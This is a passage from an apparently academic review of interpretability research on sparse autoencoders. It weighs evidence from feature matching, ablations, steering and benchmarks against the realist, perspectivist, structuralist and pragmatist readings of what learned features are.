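Mutual nearest neighbours, a local measure, barely changed. It counts how many of an item's ten closest items in one network are also among its ten closest in the other. Chance agreement is only about 1% here, whatever the number of dimensions, and the measure's correlation with capability stayed near 0.85. The distances to those neighbours did not match across networks. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed an Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, which holds that networks converge on which items are near each other but not on a common global geometry.

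### Neighbours and distances

Mutual nearest neighbours is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on numerical similarities, so comparing their results mixes up two differences. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) separated the two by adding a global measure that ignores exact distances. They connected all 1,024 items in each network by the tree with the shortest total length and counted how many of the 1,023 links the two trees shared.

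The trees agreed more than expected by chance for all 204 pairs of models, and the agreement generally increased with capability. Across the pairs, agreement between trees had a rank correlation of 0.968 with agreement on nearest neighbours.

You and colleagues then required the lengths of the shared links to agree too. Each link received a weight of

$$w = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lvert \log D_1 - \log D_2 \rvert}{\tau}\right)$$

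where $D_1$ and $D_2$ are its lengths in the two networks, each relative to a typical large distance in that network, and $\tau$ sets the tolerance. A link that is 10% longer in one network than in the other gets a weight of 0.91 at $\tau = 1$, 0.39 at $\tau = 0.1$ and almost nothing at $\tau = 0.01$. They applied the same weights to shared neighbours. The table shows how much of the original agreement remained, on average.

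| Tolerance $\tau$ | Nearest neighbours | Tree links |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

The local and global measures fell together, so whether a measure includes distances seems to matter more than whether it is local or global. Any stricter requirement would lower the scores, as You and colleagues acknowledge, but the increase with capability also became weaker, which is more informative. The same pattern appeared with a different definition of distance and with videos and text in place of pictures and captions.

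Two features of the measures limit these conclusions. The strictest settings heavily penalize distances that nearly match, since at $\tau = 0.01$ a mismatch of only 1% reduces a link's weight by 63%. By a rough calculation, the 85.6% at $\tau = 1$ corresponds to a typical mismatch of about 17%. Distances therefore differ across the networks, but may still be fairly similar. Some of that similarity could arise even if the networks were not alike, because distances between points in high-dimensional spaces tend to be similar.

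The tree is also only partly a measure of global structure. The shortest tree always includes the link between each item and its nearest neighbour, so these links make up at least half of it. This partly explains the correlation of 0.968. Comparing only the remaining links, which join separate groups of items, would be a stronger test of global agreement.

### Which relations the structural reading needs

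These results give little support to a structuralist who predicted that networks would share exact distances, but a good deal to one who predicted shared neighbours. "Structure persists" is therefore a usable prediction only once someone specifies which structure, as Newman's objection to Russell already suggested. The timing also matters. Gröger and colleagues arrived at neighbours after the global measures had failed, and You and colleagues tested their tree on the same models and pictures. The work on video and text is a start, but structuralists should now specify the relation, and how much deviation from it they will accept, before anyone compares a new set of networks.

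Shuffling the captions rules out chance agreement but not trivial agreement. Two networks that group pictures of snow together and captions about snow together will agree on neighbours without sharing anything sophisticated. The control with untrained networks would help too, especially for two networks of the same kind.

These scores also all measure relations among inputs, while the structural reading is about relations among features. Dictionaries P and Q describe the same activation vectors, so the inputs have the same neighbours under both, whatever the network's units are. Agreement on neighbours fits Grindrod's holism well, because his nodes are words and he compares models by which words lie near one another. Support for a structural reading of SAE features would have to come from relations among the features, such as which ones are active together. These relations would need to be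 measured across separately trained networks and compared with a baseline of repeated runs on one network.

A full realist can explain shared neighbours too. Suppose two networks have the same two features, but the second network represents the second one half as strongly. Inputs at $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$ and $(0,3)$ in the first network are then at $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1.5)$ in the second. Each input has the same nearest neighbour in both networks, although one distance has halved. Shared units at different strengths would therefore produce much the same result as shared relations without shared units, so the likelihood ratio between the two readings is probably close to 1.

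Landau and Keren object to a different step, the inference from agreement between networks to a claim about the world. Huh and colleagues link their hypothesis to convergent realism, the view that successful scientific theories come closer and closer to the structure of reality. Landau and Keren reply that the evidence is also compatible with a weaker claim, that networks trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures. They draw on the philosopher Jerry Fodor's disjunction problem. If an internal state occurs when a system encounters either a dog or a horse in bad light, the correlation alone doesn't determine whether the state represents dogs or dogs-or-poorly-lit-horses. This remains undetermined even if two networks share the state and all its neighbours.

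A structuralist who makes claims only about what is inside networks can accept this objection. It is a more serious problem for Ayonrinde and Jaburi's argument, which begins by inferring from a network's success that its representations correspond to something in the world. The weaker claim also suits a pragmatist, since similar tasks and data could lead two networks to similar solutions even if neither has found the one correct description. Landau and Keren think that deciding between these explanations requires looking at how the rest of the network uses a representation, which comparisons of geometry leave out.

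## Interventions carried from one decomposition to another

Ablating a feature tests how the rest of a network uses it, and also offers a stricter way to compare two dictionaries. A researcher can remove a feature from one dictionary, separately remove its match in the other, and check whether the network's output changes the same way both times.

Intervening on two features with similar directions doesn't guarantee similar changes, because Suvorikova and colleagues showed that two features can add the same vector on entirely different inputs. If one feature is active on dogs' ears and the other on dogs' paws, removing each one changes the activations for a different part of a picture.

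A full realist expects a feature's effect to carry over to any good dictionary, because good dictionaries should contain the same units. A perspectivist expects this between runs that differ only in seed. If the dictionaries differ in size or method, a perspectivist expects it only after a short rule translates the feature into the few features that replace it in the other dictionary. A structuralist who takes shared subspaces to be the relevant relation expects the effects of whole groups of features to carry over, but not those of single features. A pragmatist can accept that no effects carry over, since two dictionaries might do a job equally well even if no feature in one has a counterpart in the other.

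### Ablating a feature and its match

Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, ran this comparison on two vision encoders, Meta's DINOv2 and Google's SigLIP. Both networks cut a picture into patches and compute an activation vector for each patch at every layer, but SigLIP learned from pictures with captions. In each of three settings, Li trained five SAEs from different seeds, which changed both the starting weights and the order of the data. Li then sampled 128 features from each SAE and used the Hungarian algorithm to match each one with a feature in each of the other four SAEs, giving 2,560 pairs per setting.

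Let $h$ be the activations at the chosen layer, $a_i^s$ the contribution of feature $i$ from the SAE with seed $s$, and $g$ the rest of the encoder. Ablating the feature changes the output by

$$\delta_i^s = g(h - a_i^s) - g(h)$$

If $\pi(i)$ is the feature's match in the SAE with seed $t$, the output error of the pair is

$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum \lVert \delta_{\pi(i)}^t - \delta_i^s \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert \delta_i^s \rVert^2}$$

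where the sums run over 500 pictures that the SAEs did not train on. A pair passes if $\epsilon$ is at most 0.25. A match whose removal changed nothing would have an error of 1. A match that changed the output in the right direction but only half as much would just pass. If the two changes are equally large, they may differ in direction by up to 29 degrees.

The table gives the main results. A match is strong if the decoder directions and the encoder templates both have a cosine above 0.7, and weak otherwise. The last column covers weak matches for which Li tried to build a replacement from all the features of the second SAE.

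| Setting | Features | Active per vector | Pairs that pass | Strong matches that pass | Weak matches with a successful replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 552 | 12% | 304 of 512 | 2 of 2,048 |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 223 | 41% | 1,057 of 1,338 | 4 of 1,222 |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 76 | 70% | 1,790 of 2,016 | 11 of 544 |

At layer 6 of DINOv2, 208 of the 512 strong matches failed, although they meet roughly the standard Paulo and Belrose use to count a feature as shared. No weak match passed in any setting.

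Li also ran several controls. In one, the second SAE kept its random starting directions and learned only its encoder. None of the 3,200 pairs in each setting passed, as expected for random directions in a large space. In a more informative control, Li trained SAEs on random vectors with the same covariance as the real activations, which gave them the same main axes of variation but no finer pattern. Only one of 5,120 pairs passed, so the passes between ordinary SAEs don't come merely from fitting the same main axes. In a third control, Li kept each decoder direction but gave it another feature's encoder template. None of these pairs passed, even though each had a decoder cosine of exactly 1.

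The passes are concentrated in certain features. At layer 6 of DINOv2, 50 of the 640 sampled features passed with all four matches, and they account for about two thirds of the passing pairs. If every feature had the same 12% chance of passing with each match, fewer than one would be expected to pass with all four. In the other two settings, 211 and 368 features passed with all four, compared with about 19 and 153 expected if chances were equal. Like the recurring features in GPT-2, the features that passed with all four matches are evidence for full realism and perspectivism over the structural reading.

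Like other disagreement between seeds, the 88% of pairs that failed at layer 6 count against perspectivism and, less strongly, against full realism. But these SAEs were poorly suited to finding a definite list of features. DINOv2's activation vectors have 768 numbers, so the identifiability theorem cannot apply when more than 384 features are active at once, and these SAEs used 552. Each SAE also trained on only about a million DINOv2 vectors, taken from 4,000 pictures and seen roughly 80 times each, whereas Bricken and colleagues used 8 billion vectors. Some of the failures may therefore be estimation error that more data would remove.

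The share of pairs that passed also depended on dictionary size. In the setting Li used to develop the test, with 6,144 features at layer 11 of DINOv2, 41% of pairs passed. Halving the dictionary raised the share to 70%. A full realist can explain this if the larger dictionary had surplus features, like those in Song and colleagues' planted experiment.

### What a pass measures

Li also compared each pair before the later layers had acted, using the vectors that the two features add at the layer itself. The resulting layer error is

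$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$$

Here $c$ is the cosine between the decoder directions, $\rho$ is the cosine between the two features' vectors of strengths across all the patches, and $r$ is the length of the match's vector of strengths divided by the length of the first feature's.

As an invented example, suppose a feature has strengths 4, 3 and 0 on three patches, its match has strengths 4, 0 and 3, and their directions have a cosine of 0.98. Both lists have Euclidean length 5, so $r = 1$, and $\rho = 16/25 = 0.64$. The layer error is $1 + 1 - 2 \times 0.98 \times 0.64 \approx 0.75$, three times the limit, even though the directions almost coincide. If the match had the same strengths as the feature on every patch, the error would be 0.04.

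The formula also partly explains why some strong matches fail. For given $c$ and $\rho$, the layer error is smallest when $r = c\rho$, where it equals $1 - (c\rho)^2$. A pair can therefore meet the limit of 0.25 only if $c\rho$ is at least 0.87. A pair with a decoder cosine of 0.75 counts as a strong match if its templates also agree, but its layer error will exceed the limit however similar the two features' activity is. Some of the 208 failures at layer 6 may therefore reflect a stricter standard of similarity rather than a difference that appears only when the network runs.

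The later layers changed few verdicts. The rule that a pair passes whenever its layer error is at most 0.25 gave the wrong verdict for only 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting. Li adopted this rule after seeing the first results, but it did about as well on a second sample of features. On entirely new pictures, one pair was still a clear exception, with a layer error of 0.18 and an output error of 0.45. However, in two of the three settings only one block of layers followed the ablation, so small differences had little opportunity to grow.

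A pass is therefore mainly evidence that two SAEs have found the same direction with the same activity. It doesn't show that the feature is one of the network's own units, because a sparsity penalty could have produced the same artefact in both runs, and subtracting it would then have the same effect both times. Joshi and colleagues draw a similar distinction using a model that refuses requests. If changing some activations changes how often it refuses, those activations influence refusal under the tested conditions, but they need not be the mechanism of refusal.

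### Features without a counterpart

A feature with a weak match might still have a counterpart if the second SAE has split it into several narrower features. Li tested this by fitting a weighted sum of the contributions of all the second SAE's features to the original feature's contribution, then ablating that sum. This succeeded for at most 11 of the weak matches in any setting, as the last column of the table shows. A simpler search, which summed at most eight features without rescaling them, did no better.

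Splitting therefore explains very few of the weak matches. If one SAE had a single feature for base64 and another had separate features for its letters and its digits, the sum of the two narrow features should come close to the broad one. The reverse replacement would fail, because the broad feature covers both letters and digits. But Li compared the SAEs in both directions, so widespread splitting should have produced many successful replacements.

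The result could hold even if, as Gerasimov and colleagues claim, unstable features in different runs span the same subspace. If one run's features are another's in a rotated basis, reproducing them requires a kind of combination that Li's method doesn't allow. This happens with the earlier example of a plane with three decoder directions 120 degrees apart and an equally accurate copy rotated by 60 degrees. In Li's weighted sum, each feature keeps its own pattern of activity, so one fixed set of weights has to work for every point. When activations fill the plane evenly, even the best weights leave a layer error of about 0.64, so the replacement would fail although both dictionaries describe the same plane.

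Rotation therefore predicts the failures too, as do the other explanations of unstable features, which are that each SAE finds only part of a long list of features, or that the unstable ones are left over from the random starting weights. The likelihood ratios among these explanations are all close to 1, and the experiment mainly counts against splitting.

Ablating whole groups would distinguish them better. In the example of the plane, removing all three features of either dictionary removes the entire activation vector, so both ablations change the output in the same way. If the unstable features in a real network form small rotated groups, removing a group from one SAE should have nearly the same effect as removing the corresponding group from another. Features missing from one of the SAEs would still fail this test. Researchers would have to identify the groups without looking at the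 effects of ablation, and compare the results with those for equally large groups of unrelated features.

The two studies also differ in other ways, so both findings could hold for the same network. Gerasimov and colleagues studied the language model GPT-2, using TopK autoencoders with 64 active features. Li studied vision encoders, using autoencoders with an L1 penalty and between 76 and 552 active features. Gerasimov and colleagues compared the directions of unstable features as a group and ignored when the features were active, while Li compared single features and took their activity into account.

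### Making two interventions equally strong

Ablation removes a feature entirely, so the researcher doesn't need to choose a strength. With steering or transplanted activations, the researcher has to decide when two interventions count as equally strong, and this decision can change whether an effect carries over to another decomposition.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes*, studied this with pairs of sentences that require different verbs, such as "is" after a singular subject and "are" after a plural one. They took a few SAE features, computed how the features' strengths differed between the two sentences, and added the corresponding vector to the model's activations for one sentence. The intervention succeeded if the model then preferred the other sentence's verb.

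They did this with two sets of feature strengths from the same dictionary. The first came from the SAE's encoder. For the second, they kept the features that the encoder had made active and refitted their strengths so that the reconstruction was at least as good. They then rescaled the second intervention to be as strong as the first. They defined an intervention's strength either as the total length of the added vectors or as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which here measures how far the intervention moves the model's next-word probabilities from their original values.

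On 304 new inputs to Llama 3.1 8B, the encoder's strengths produced 175 successes. When the lengths were equal, the refitted strengths failed on 11 of those 175 inputs and succeeded on one other. When the KL divergences were equal, the two sets of strengths produced the same outcome on every input. A researcher using the same model, dictionary and features could therefore report either that 6% of the effects failed to carry over or that all of them carried over, depending on which quantity was held equal.

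Neither definition is always better. On 24 inputs that tested "himself" against "herself", the effects were closest when Zhang and colleagues equalised the vectors' lengths separately at each word. Equalising KL divergence also makes agreement easier, because it compares probabilities that include those of the two verbs used to judge success. Compared with no rescaling, calibrating without the two answer words brought the effects closer together for verbs but moved them further apart for "himself" and "herself". The researchers therefore treat this kind of calibration as a way to diagnose the remaining disagreement, not as proof that two interventions are equivalent.

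Their study compares two codes within one dictionary. The problem can only be worse between dictionaries, where the directions differ too. Even Li's ablations implicitly compare strengths through the ratio $r$. A match with the same direction and activity but 45% of the strength has a layer error of $(1 - 0.45)^2 \approx 0.30$ and would probably fail, although a single rescaling would make it identical. Such a pair counts as a success only if strength does not have to carry over.

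The sign has to carry over as well. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* describes a steering test on a small network with planted features, where one SAE direction pointed the opposite way from the planted feature it matched. The first version of the code pushed the activations along the SAE direction, and the measured effect was exactly zero because the network's output layer replaces negative numbers with zero. This mistake is easy to make when researchers match features by the absolute value of the cosine, which discards the sign.

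Matching the strength of interventions is also only the first step towards showing that they transfer. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) compares steering methods at equal KL divergence, and its own method has the largest effect in 15 of 16 combinations of model and task. This ranking shows how well the methods steer relative to each other, but not whether a feature from one method has a counterpart in another.

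### Whether a feature's activity predicts its effect

Researchers often choose features by when they are active and then use them for interventions. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) shows that a feature's activity generally does not reliably predict the effects of intervening on it. Matching two dictionaries by activity is therefore generally not enough, and the interventions need to be repeated.

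Guo and colleagues give a simple example of why. Suppose that two numbers in the activation vector are equal on all ordinary inputs, and that only the second affects the output. A researcher who sees only ordinary inputs will find that the output rises by 1 whenever the first number does, but raising the first number alone has no effect. Guo and colleagues also prove a general version of this result. If an intervention moves the activations in a direction in which they don't naturally vary, no statistic of the activations and outputs determines the size or even the sign of the effect.

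The network's gradient, which gives the output's sensitivity to a small change in each activation, supplies the missing information. If $H$ stands for the activations, $F(H)$ for the log-probability of the correct answer and $\Delta(H)$ for the change that the intervention makes, the predicted average effect is

$$\alpha(\Delta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(H)^{\top} \nabla F(H)\big]$$

Guo and colleagues compared this gradient-based prediction with one from a linear probe, which regresses the output on a feature's signal at the last word of the prompt. They used four language models and tasks such as naming a country's capital. When they ablated single features, the gradient correctly predicted the direction of the effect in 91–97% of cases, depending on the model, and the probe in 17–35%. The probe scored below 50% partly because they counted a prediction of no effect as wrong, and many features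 were never active at the last word, the only position the probe used. The gradient was also better at identifying which features were worth ablating. Its predictions became unreliable when features were steered at five times their highest observed strength.

This result limits what a structuralist can infer from patterns of joint activity. Bhalla and colleagues found that those patterns were more consistent across SAEs than decoder directions were, but two features with the same activity can still have different effects if their directions differ. A structuralist who wants to include causal relations among features has to measure the effects separately.

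Matching average effects is not enough either. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, ablated the same feature in many contexts and compared the changes in the model's output. Few features changed it in one consistent direction. Features involved in copying or rule-following had especially scattered effects, which makes sense because the correct output depends on what the model is copying. Two features could therefore have the same average effect and still have different effects in most contexts. Li's output error avoids this problem because it compares the changes patch by patch.

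### Other dictionary sizes and methods

To tell full realism apart from perspectivism, researchers would have to carry interventions between dictionaries of different sizes or between different methods. The studies that come closest change the size or the method but don't follow a feature from one dictionary to another.

Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, tried to predict how cleanly a feature would steer a model, meaning how consistent its effect is across contexts and how few other features it disturbs. The predictions used properties measured before steering, such as how crowded the feature's neighbourhood is and how directly it affects particular output words. They beat simple baselines on all four models tested, though only weakly on Gemma 2 2B. On Llama 3.1 8B, they still worked when Duan replaced SAEs of about 32,000 features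 with SAEs of about 128,000, but were less reliable for selecting clean features.

Structuralists look for the sort of relation that persists when the dictionary changes, such as a link between features' geometry and their effects. But the best predictor differed between models, with crowding the best in GPT-2, for example, but not in Pythia 70M. Duan's result also doesn't favour the structural reading over full realism, because real units could have crowded neighbourhoods too.

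Hoang and colleagues compared three kinds of SAE on Gemma 2 2B, each with about 65,000 features. For each kind, they selected the features that were active on nearly all examples of a task and ablated them together. This lowered accuracy in all 12 combinations of task and SAE, by 4 to 82 percentage points, and always by more than ablating the same number of similarly active features did. So all three methods found features that mattered to the tasks.

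This looks like the pragmatist's pattern of success without transfer, although the interventions were far from equally effective. In a task where the model had to learn arbitrary labels for words, ablating nine TopK features reduced accuracy to 18%, while ablating 25 features of an SAE with an L1 penalty reduced it only to 77%. The three dictionaries may also share some features. Hoang and colleagues checked whether features recurred across tasks within each dictionary, but did not match them across dictionaries.

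Shi and colleagues report that Marks and colleagues compared SAE features with neurons in Pythia 70M while studying how the model makes verbs agree with their subjects. About 100 features were enough to explain most of the model's performance, whereas explaining half of it took about 1,500 neurons. A pragmatist who wants a short explanation has a good reason to choose the features. But the neurons carry out the same computation, so a perspectivist should be able to say which combination of neurons has the same effect as each feature, and to confirm it by removing that combination and comparing the outputs.

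## Success in practical tasks

The finding that 100 features performed as well as 1,500 neurons is a success for pragmatism, but it doesn't favour any reading because all of them predict that features can be useful. Full realists expect a list of true features to be useful, perspectivists expect a feature to be useful from its own standpoint, and structuralists expect any dictionary that preserves the important relations to serve many purposes. Evidence that different tasks favour different dictionaries, as pragmatists predict, would be more informative. So would evidence that the features that recur across runs are also the most useful, which fits full realism and perspectivism better.

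Researchers often infer more than this from success. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) point out that Anthropic's researchers use steering both to control a model and to confirm that they have interpreted its features correctly. Ronge and colleagues tried to reproduce Anthropic's results with public SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B. Basic demonstrations worked, but the effects depended heavily on the layer, the steering strength and the context. Steering that works only at a well-chosen strength is weaker evidence that the feature is a real unit, because trying many strengths gives a wrong feature more chances to succeed. Ronge and colleagues conclude that the field should prioritize reliable prediction and control of a model's output over interpreting its internal representations. A full realist could follow this advice, since it concerns priorities.

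### Detecting a concept and steering towards it

Ronge and colleagues borrow Freiesleben's definition of representation. It says that a part of a model represents a concept if it is active when the concept is present and if manipulating it changes the concept's role in the model's predictions. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested approximate versions of both conditions. It took 500 concepts from the public labels of SAE features for Gemma 2 and compared methods at two layers each of the 2B and 9B models. Each concept had 144 training passages, half of which expressed it.

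The detection score is the chance that a method ranks a passage with the concept above one without it, so guessing scores 0.5. For steering, the model answered general instructions while a method pushed it towards the concept. Another language model then separately rated each answer from 0 to 2 for including the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and any rating of 0 makes the score 0.

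| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, which fine-tunes a small set of added weights | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, one direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between the average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature whose label supplied the concept | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with the training passages | 0.917 | 0.157 |
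| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The probe was far better than the labelled SAE features at detection and worse at steering, at all four layers and on passages and instructions held back for testing. This looks like the reversal a pragmatist predicts, but a realist can also explain it with one fixed list of features. Suppose a network has two features with directions $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$ and strengths $a$ and $b$, so the activation vector is $(a + b,\; b)$. To read off $a$, a probe has to subtract the second number from the first, so it uses the direction $(1, -1)$. To raise $a$ by 1 and leave $b$ alone, a researcher has to add $(1, 0)$. Adding the probe's direction instead would raise $a$ by 2 and lower $b$ by 1. The best direction for detecting a feature can therefore differ from the best one for steering with it, which is one reason an SAE has both an encoder template and a decoder direction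 for each feature.

The two SAE rows come from the same dictionaries. Choosing features with the training passages greatly improved detection but barely changed steering, which agrees with Guo and colleagues' finding that a feature's activity poorly predicts its effects.

The simple difference between averages beat the SAE features at both tasks. If the dictionaries contained the network's own units for these concepts, and the labels were correct, the SAE features should have worked at least as well for steering. But Wu and colleagues attribute part of the poor result to automatic labels, which tend to describe individual words and miss broader concepts.

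### Better labels for the same kind of dictionary

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) tested this explanation in *Steering LLMs?* by labelling features a different way. They used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". For each pair of feature and tag, they measured how well the share of a post's words that activated the feature predicted whether the post had the tag. They discarded rare tags, as well as features that seemed unlikely to affect the output, and kept the 50 best pairs in each forum. They then steered Gemma 2 9B with these features and scored the results using the AxBench method.

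With labels from several forums, the SAE features steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though still less well than prompting. A hundred randomly chosen features with their public labels scored about as poorly as before, so the improvement came from the new procedure's better choice and labelling of features, not from the SAEs. Dropping the check on whether a feature was likely to affect the output made only a modest difference, so activity was a better guide to steering here than Guo and colleagues' results suggest.

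The comparison with LoRA is uneven because AxBench sampled its concepts from all the labels, while Jørgensen and Hansen kept the concepts that their SAEs captured best. Jørgensen and Hansen also reused LoRA's old scores instead of running it on the new concepts. Prompting improved with the new labels, perhaps because they were simpler, and LoRA might have improved too. Jørgensen and Hansen say that AxBench used one steering strength for all features, but Wu and colleagues report choosing a strength for each concept, so this probably doesn't explain the gap.

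A low steering score is therefore weak evidence against a dictionary's features, since the labels may be at fault. The improved scores are also weak evidence for full realism, because a dictionary of about 131,000 features can contain 50 that steer well without being a correct list of the network's units.

### Known and unknown concepts

To recognise a known concept, one can train a classifier on SAE features or directly on the activations. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches. According to *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026), plain logistic regression on the activations did better even when there were few labelled examples, when some labels were wrong, and when the test data differed from the training data.

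A full realist who trusts current dictionaries will find the result for few labelled examples the hardest to explain. With plenty of examples, an ordinary classifier can learn a suitable direction, and any dictionary that keeps the relevant information should do about equally well. With few examples, a list of the network's true features ought to help, because the researcher only has to find the right entry. In GPT-2, for example, the researcher would choose one of 16,384 features instead of estimating 768 numbers. The realist can reply that the dictionaries are poor or that the concepts tested are not single features of the network.

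Lamsiyah and colleagues cite a study by Gallifant and colleagues (2025) that reported better results for SAEs. In that study, classifiers on SAE features did well against classifiers that used only the last word's activations. When Kantamneni and colleagues added a stronger baseline that combined the activations of all the words in a passage, much of the apparent advantage of their own SAE classifiers disappeared. Lamsiyah and colleagues caution that this doesn't fully explain the disagreement, because both studies also combined information across words. Still, the result from Kantamneni and colleagues shows that an SAE's success can depend on being compared with a weak baseline.

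SAEs have a clearer advantage when nobody has named the concept in advance. Probes, differences between averages and ReFT-r1 all need labelled examples, so they can't be used to discover unexpected concepts. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite Peng and colleagues (2025) in support of using SAE features for such exploration. SAEs have also had at least one success in controlling a model. Wu and colleagues mention work by Karvonen and colleagues (2024) on stopping a model from writing regular expressions, a notation for text patterns, in its code. No other method in the comparison was better at both preventing the expressions and preserving the model's other abilities.

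For exploration, unstable features could be more useful than the stable ones usually preferred. The feature for abbreviated country names in Supreme Court citations had no counterpart in Paulo and Belrose's second run, but someone looking for overlooked patterns in legal text might still find it useful. Several dictionaries with different features could suggest more such patterns than several identical ones. A pragmatist would welcome this result, but a realist could also accept it if each run found a different part of a long list of real features.

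### Whether benchmarks rank dictionaries differently

AxBench mostly compares SAEs with other methods. To compare dictionaries with one another, researchers often use *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager et al., 2025), a suite of tests. One test measures how well a classifier can identify a concept from only a few features. Another uses a classifier trained on misleading data, such as biographies in which every doctor is a man, and measures how much ablating the gender features reduces its bias. A third ablates the features for one category, such as a profession, and checks whether classifiers for other categories still work. A fourth, RAVEL, measures whether interventions on features can change one attribute of something without changing related ones. A pragmatist would predict that different dictionaries often score best on different tests.

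Chanin measured how far the tests agree. They ranked four very different SAEs fairly similarly, with an average rank correlation of 0.44 between tests. For four SAEs that differed in only one setting, the correlation was 0.08, so the tests' rankings were almost unrelated.

This fits the pragmatist's prediction, but noise could also explain it, and more simply. Chanin trained each of the four similar SAEs from three seeds and found that on several tests, including the one for misleading data, a different SAE scored best with each seed. Such noise hides agreement between tests. If two tests measured the same quality, but only 10% of the variation in each score came from that quality, the correlation between the scores would be just 0.1. Only 7 of 34 scores separated the four SAEs more clearly than chance would, and four of those measured reconstruction. A pragmatist needs reversals that recur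 across seeds, and the differences between these SAEs are too small to show any.

Chanin also tested the benchmarks on artificial data with 16,384 planted features, which let him check whether SAEs that scored well had learned the right features. He trained 35 SAEs with room for 4,096 features each. When a classifier could use 16 of an SAE's features to identify a planted feature, its accuracy was above 99% for almost every SAE. But the average cosine similarity between the SAEs' features and their planted counterparts ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. SAEs could therefore succeed almost perfectly at this task with quite inaccurate features, as Joshi and colleagues' distinction between tasks would suggest.

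On the test with misleading data, 11 of the 35 trained SAEs scored higher than a dictionary made of exact copies of planted features. Chanin takes this as evidence that the test is faulty and advises against using it. A pragmatist might answer that the true features were less useful for the task. But the test ablates a fixed number of features, ten in this case, however few of them carry the misleading concept. Someone who wanted to remove the bias with the exact dictionary could stop after the relevant feature, so the low score may reflect the test's rules more than a real conflict between truth and usefulness.

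The planted data also produced a reversal that a full realist can accept. As SAEs used more features at once, their directions continued to match the planted ones well, but beyond some point the features were increasingly active on the wrong inputs. The SAE that best matched the planted directions was therefore not always the best at activating features on the right inputs, even though there was only one correct list of features. So in at least one case where the truth is known, the realist is right that reversals occur because imperfect dictionaries err in different places.

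### Whether recurring features are more useful

If real units explain success, features that recur across seeds (stable features) should contribute more to it than those that don't. Gerasimov and colleagues found that in GPT-2, removing stable features damaged the reconstruction and next-word predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The dictionary has only about 1,600 unstable features, so at that ratio, even removing all of them is matched with removing just 400 of the 8,500 stable ones.

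Unstable features were active on 0.18% of words on average, and stable ones on 0.44%. There were four unstable features for every stable one, so the unstable groups were active about 1.6 times as often in total, and frequency alone can't explain the difference. But stable features also reached high strengths more often, and the experiment did not correct for this. Removing a feature active at strength $a$ adds roughly $a^2$ to the squared error, so stable features would only need to be about 1.3 times as strong to cancel the unstable groups' extra activity ($1.3^2 \approx 1.7$). If they were stronger than that, removing them would be more harmful than removing the unstable groups.

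Strength and frequency could also explain why the stable features recur. A feature that is often strongly active does more to reduce the training loss, so each run is more likely to learn it. The same two properties would then make a feature both reproducible and more damaging to remove, whether or not it was one of the network's own units. Lim and colleagues found that frequency is only a weak predictor of stability, which reduces this worry for frequency but not for strength. A better experiment would pair each stable feature with an unstable one of similar frequency and strength, then compare how removing each affects GPT-2's predictions. If removing the stable features still had larger effects, that would be evidence that the later layers rely on them in particular.

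Gerasimov and colleagues also compared whole dictionaries. They pooled the features that recurred most into one dictionary and those that recurred least into another, then trained each further on about 2 million tokens. The first reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary dictionary. The second did worse than an SAE trained from random starting weights on the same amount of data. This is unsurprising, because a dictionary of the rarest features lacks the common ones that do most of the reconstruction.

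The table compares the dictionary of highly recurrent features with an ordinary one. The last column gives the smallest difference between single runs that Chanin considers reliable for each test, based on repeated tests of an SAE for Gemma 2 2B. Those thresholds are only a rough guide for GPT-2. In the last two rows, they also come from tests that ablated 10 and 50 features respectively, instead of 20.

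| Test | Ordinary dictionary | Recurrent features | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification with one feature | 0.656 | 0.673 | 0.035 |
| Accuracy of automatic descriptions | 0.818 | 0.850 | 0.016 |
| Removing bias from misleading data | 0.269 | 0.258 | 0.031 |
| Affecting only the intended category | 0.107 | 0.090 | 0.083 |

Only the improvement in automatic descriptions exceeds its threshold. Descriptions can be accurate even for a random network's features, so this gain is weak evidence of what GPT-2 uses. The dictionaries performed about equally well on the other three tests. A pragmatist can conclude that stability brought no clear benefit for these purposes, and a realist can conclude that choosing recurrent features did not hurt performance.

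### A common cause of success

A pragmatist can object that we don't need to explain why a feature succeeds. If it serves someone's purpose, that is enough reason to accept it. The further hypothesis that it works because it is one of the network's true features doesn't change how to use it. Different successes may also have different causes, such as a good label in one case and a convenient choice of layer in another.

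Realists answer that a dictionary of true features should also succeed at tasks nobody has tried yet. Suppose, with invented numbers, that such a dictionary has a 0.9 chance of succeeding at each of six unrelated tasks, and a merely convenient dictionary has a 0.3 chance. If the dictionary succeeds at all six, the likelihood ratio in favour of true features is $3^6 = 729$. Each failure divides the ratio by 7, because failure has a probability of 0.1 if the features are true and 0.7 if they are merely convenient. Four successes and two failures would give a ratio of only $81/49$, or about 1.7. Current SAEs have a mixed record, which falls well short of the broad success the argument needs.

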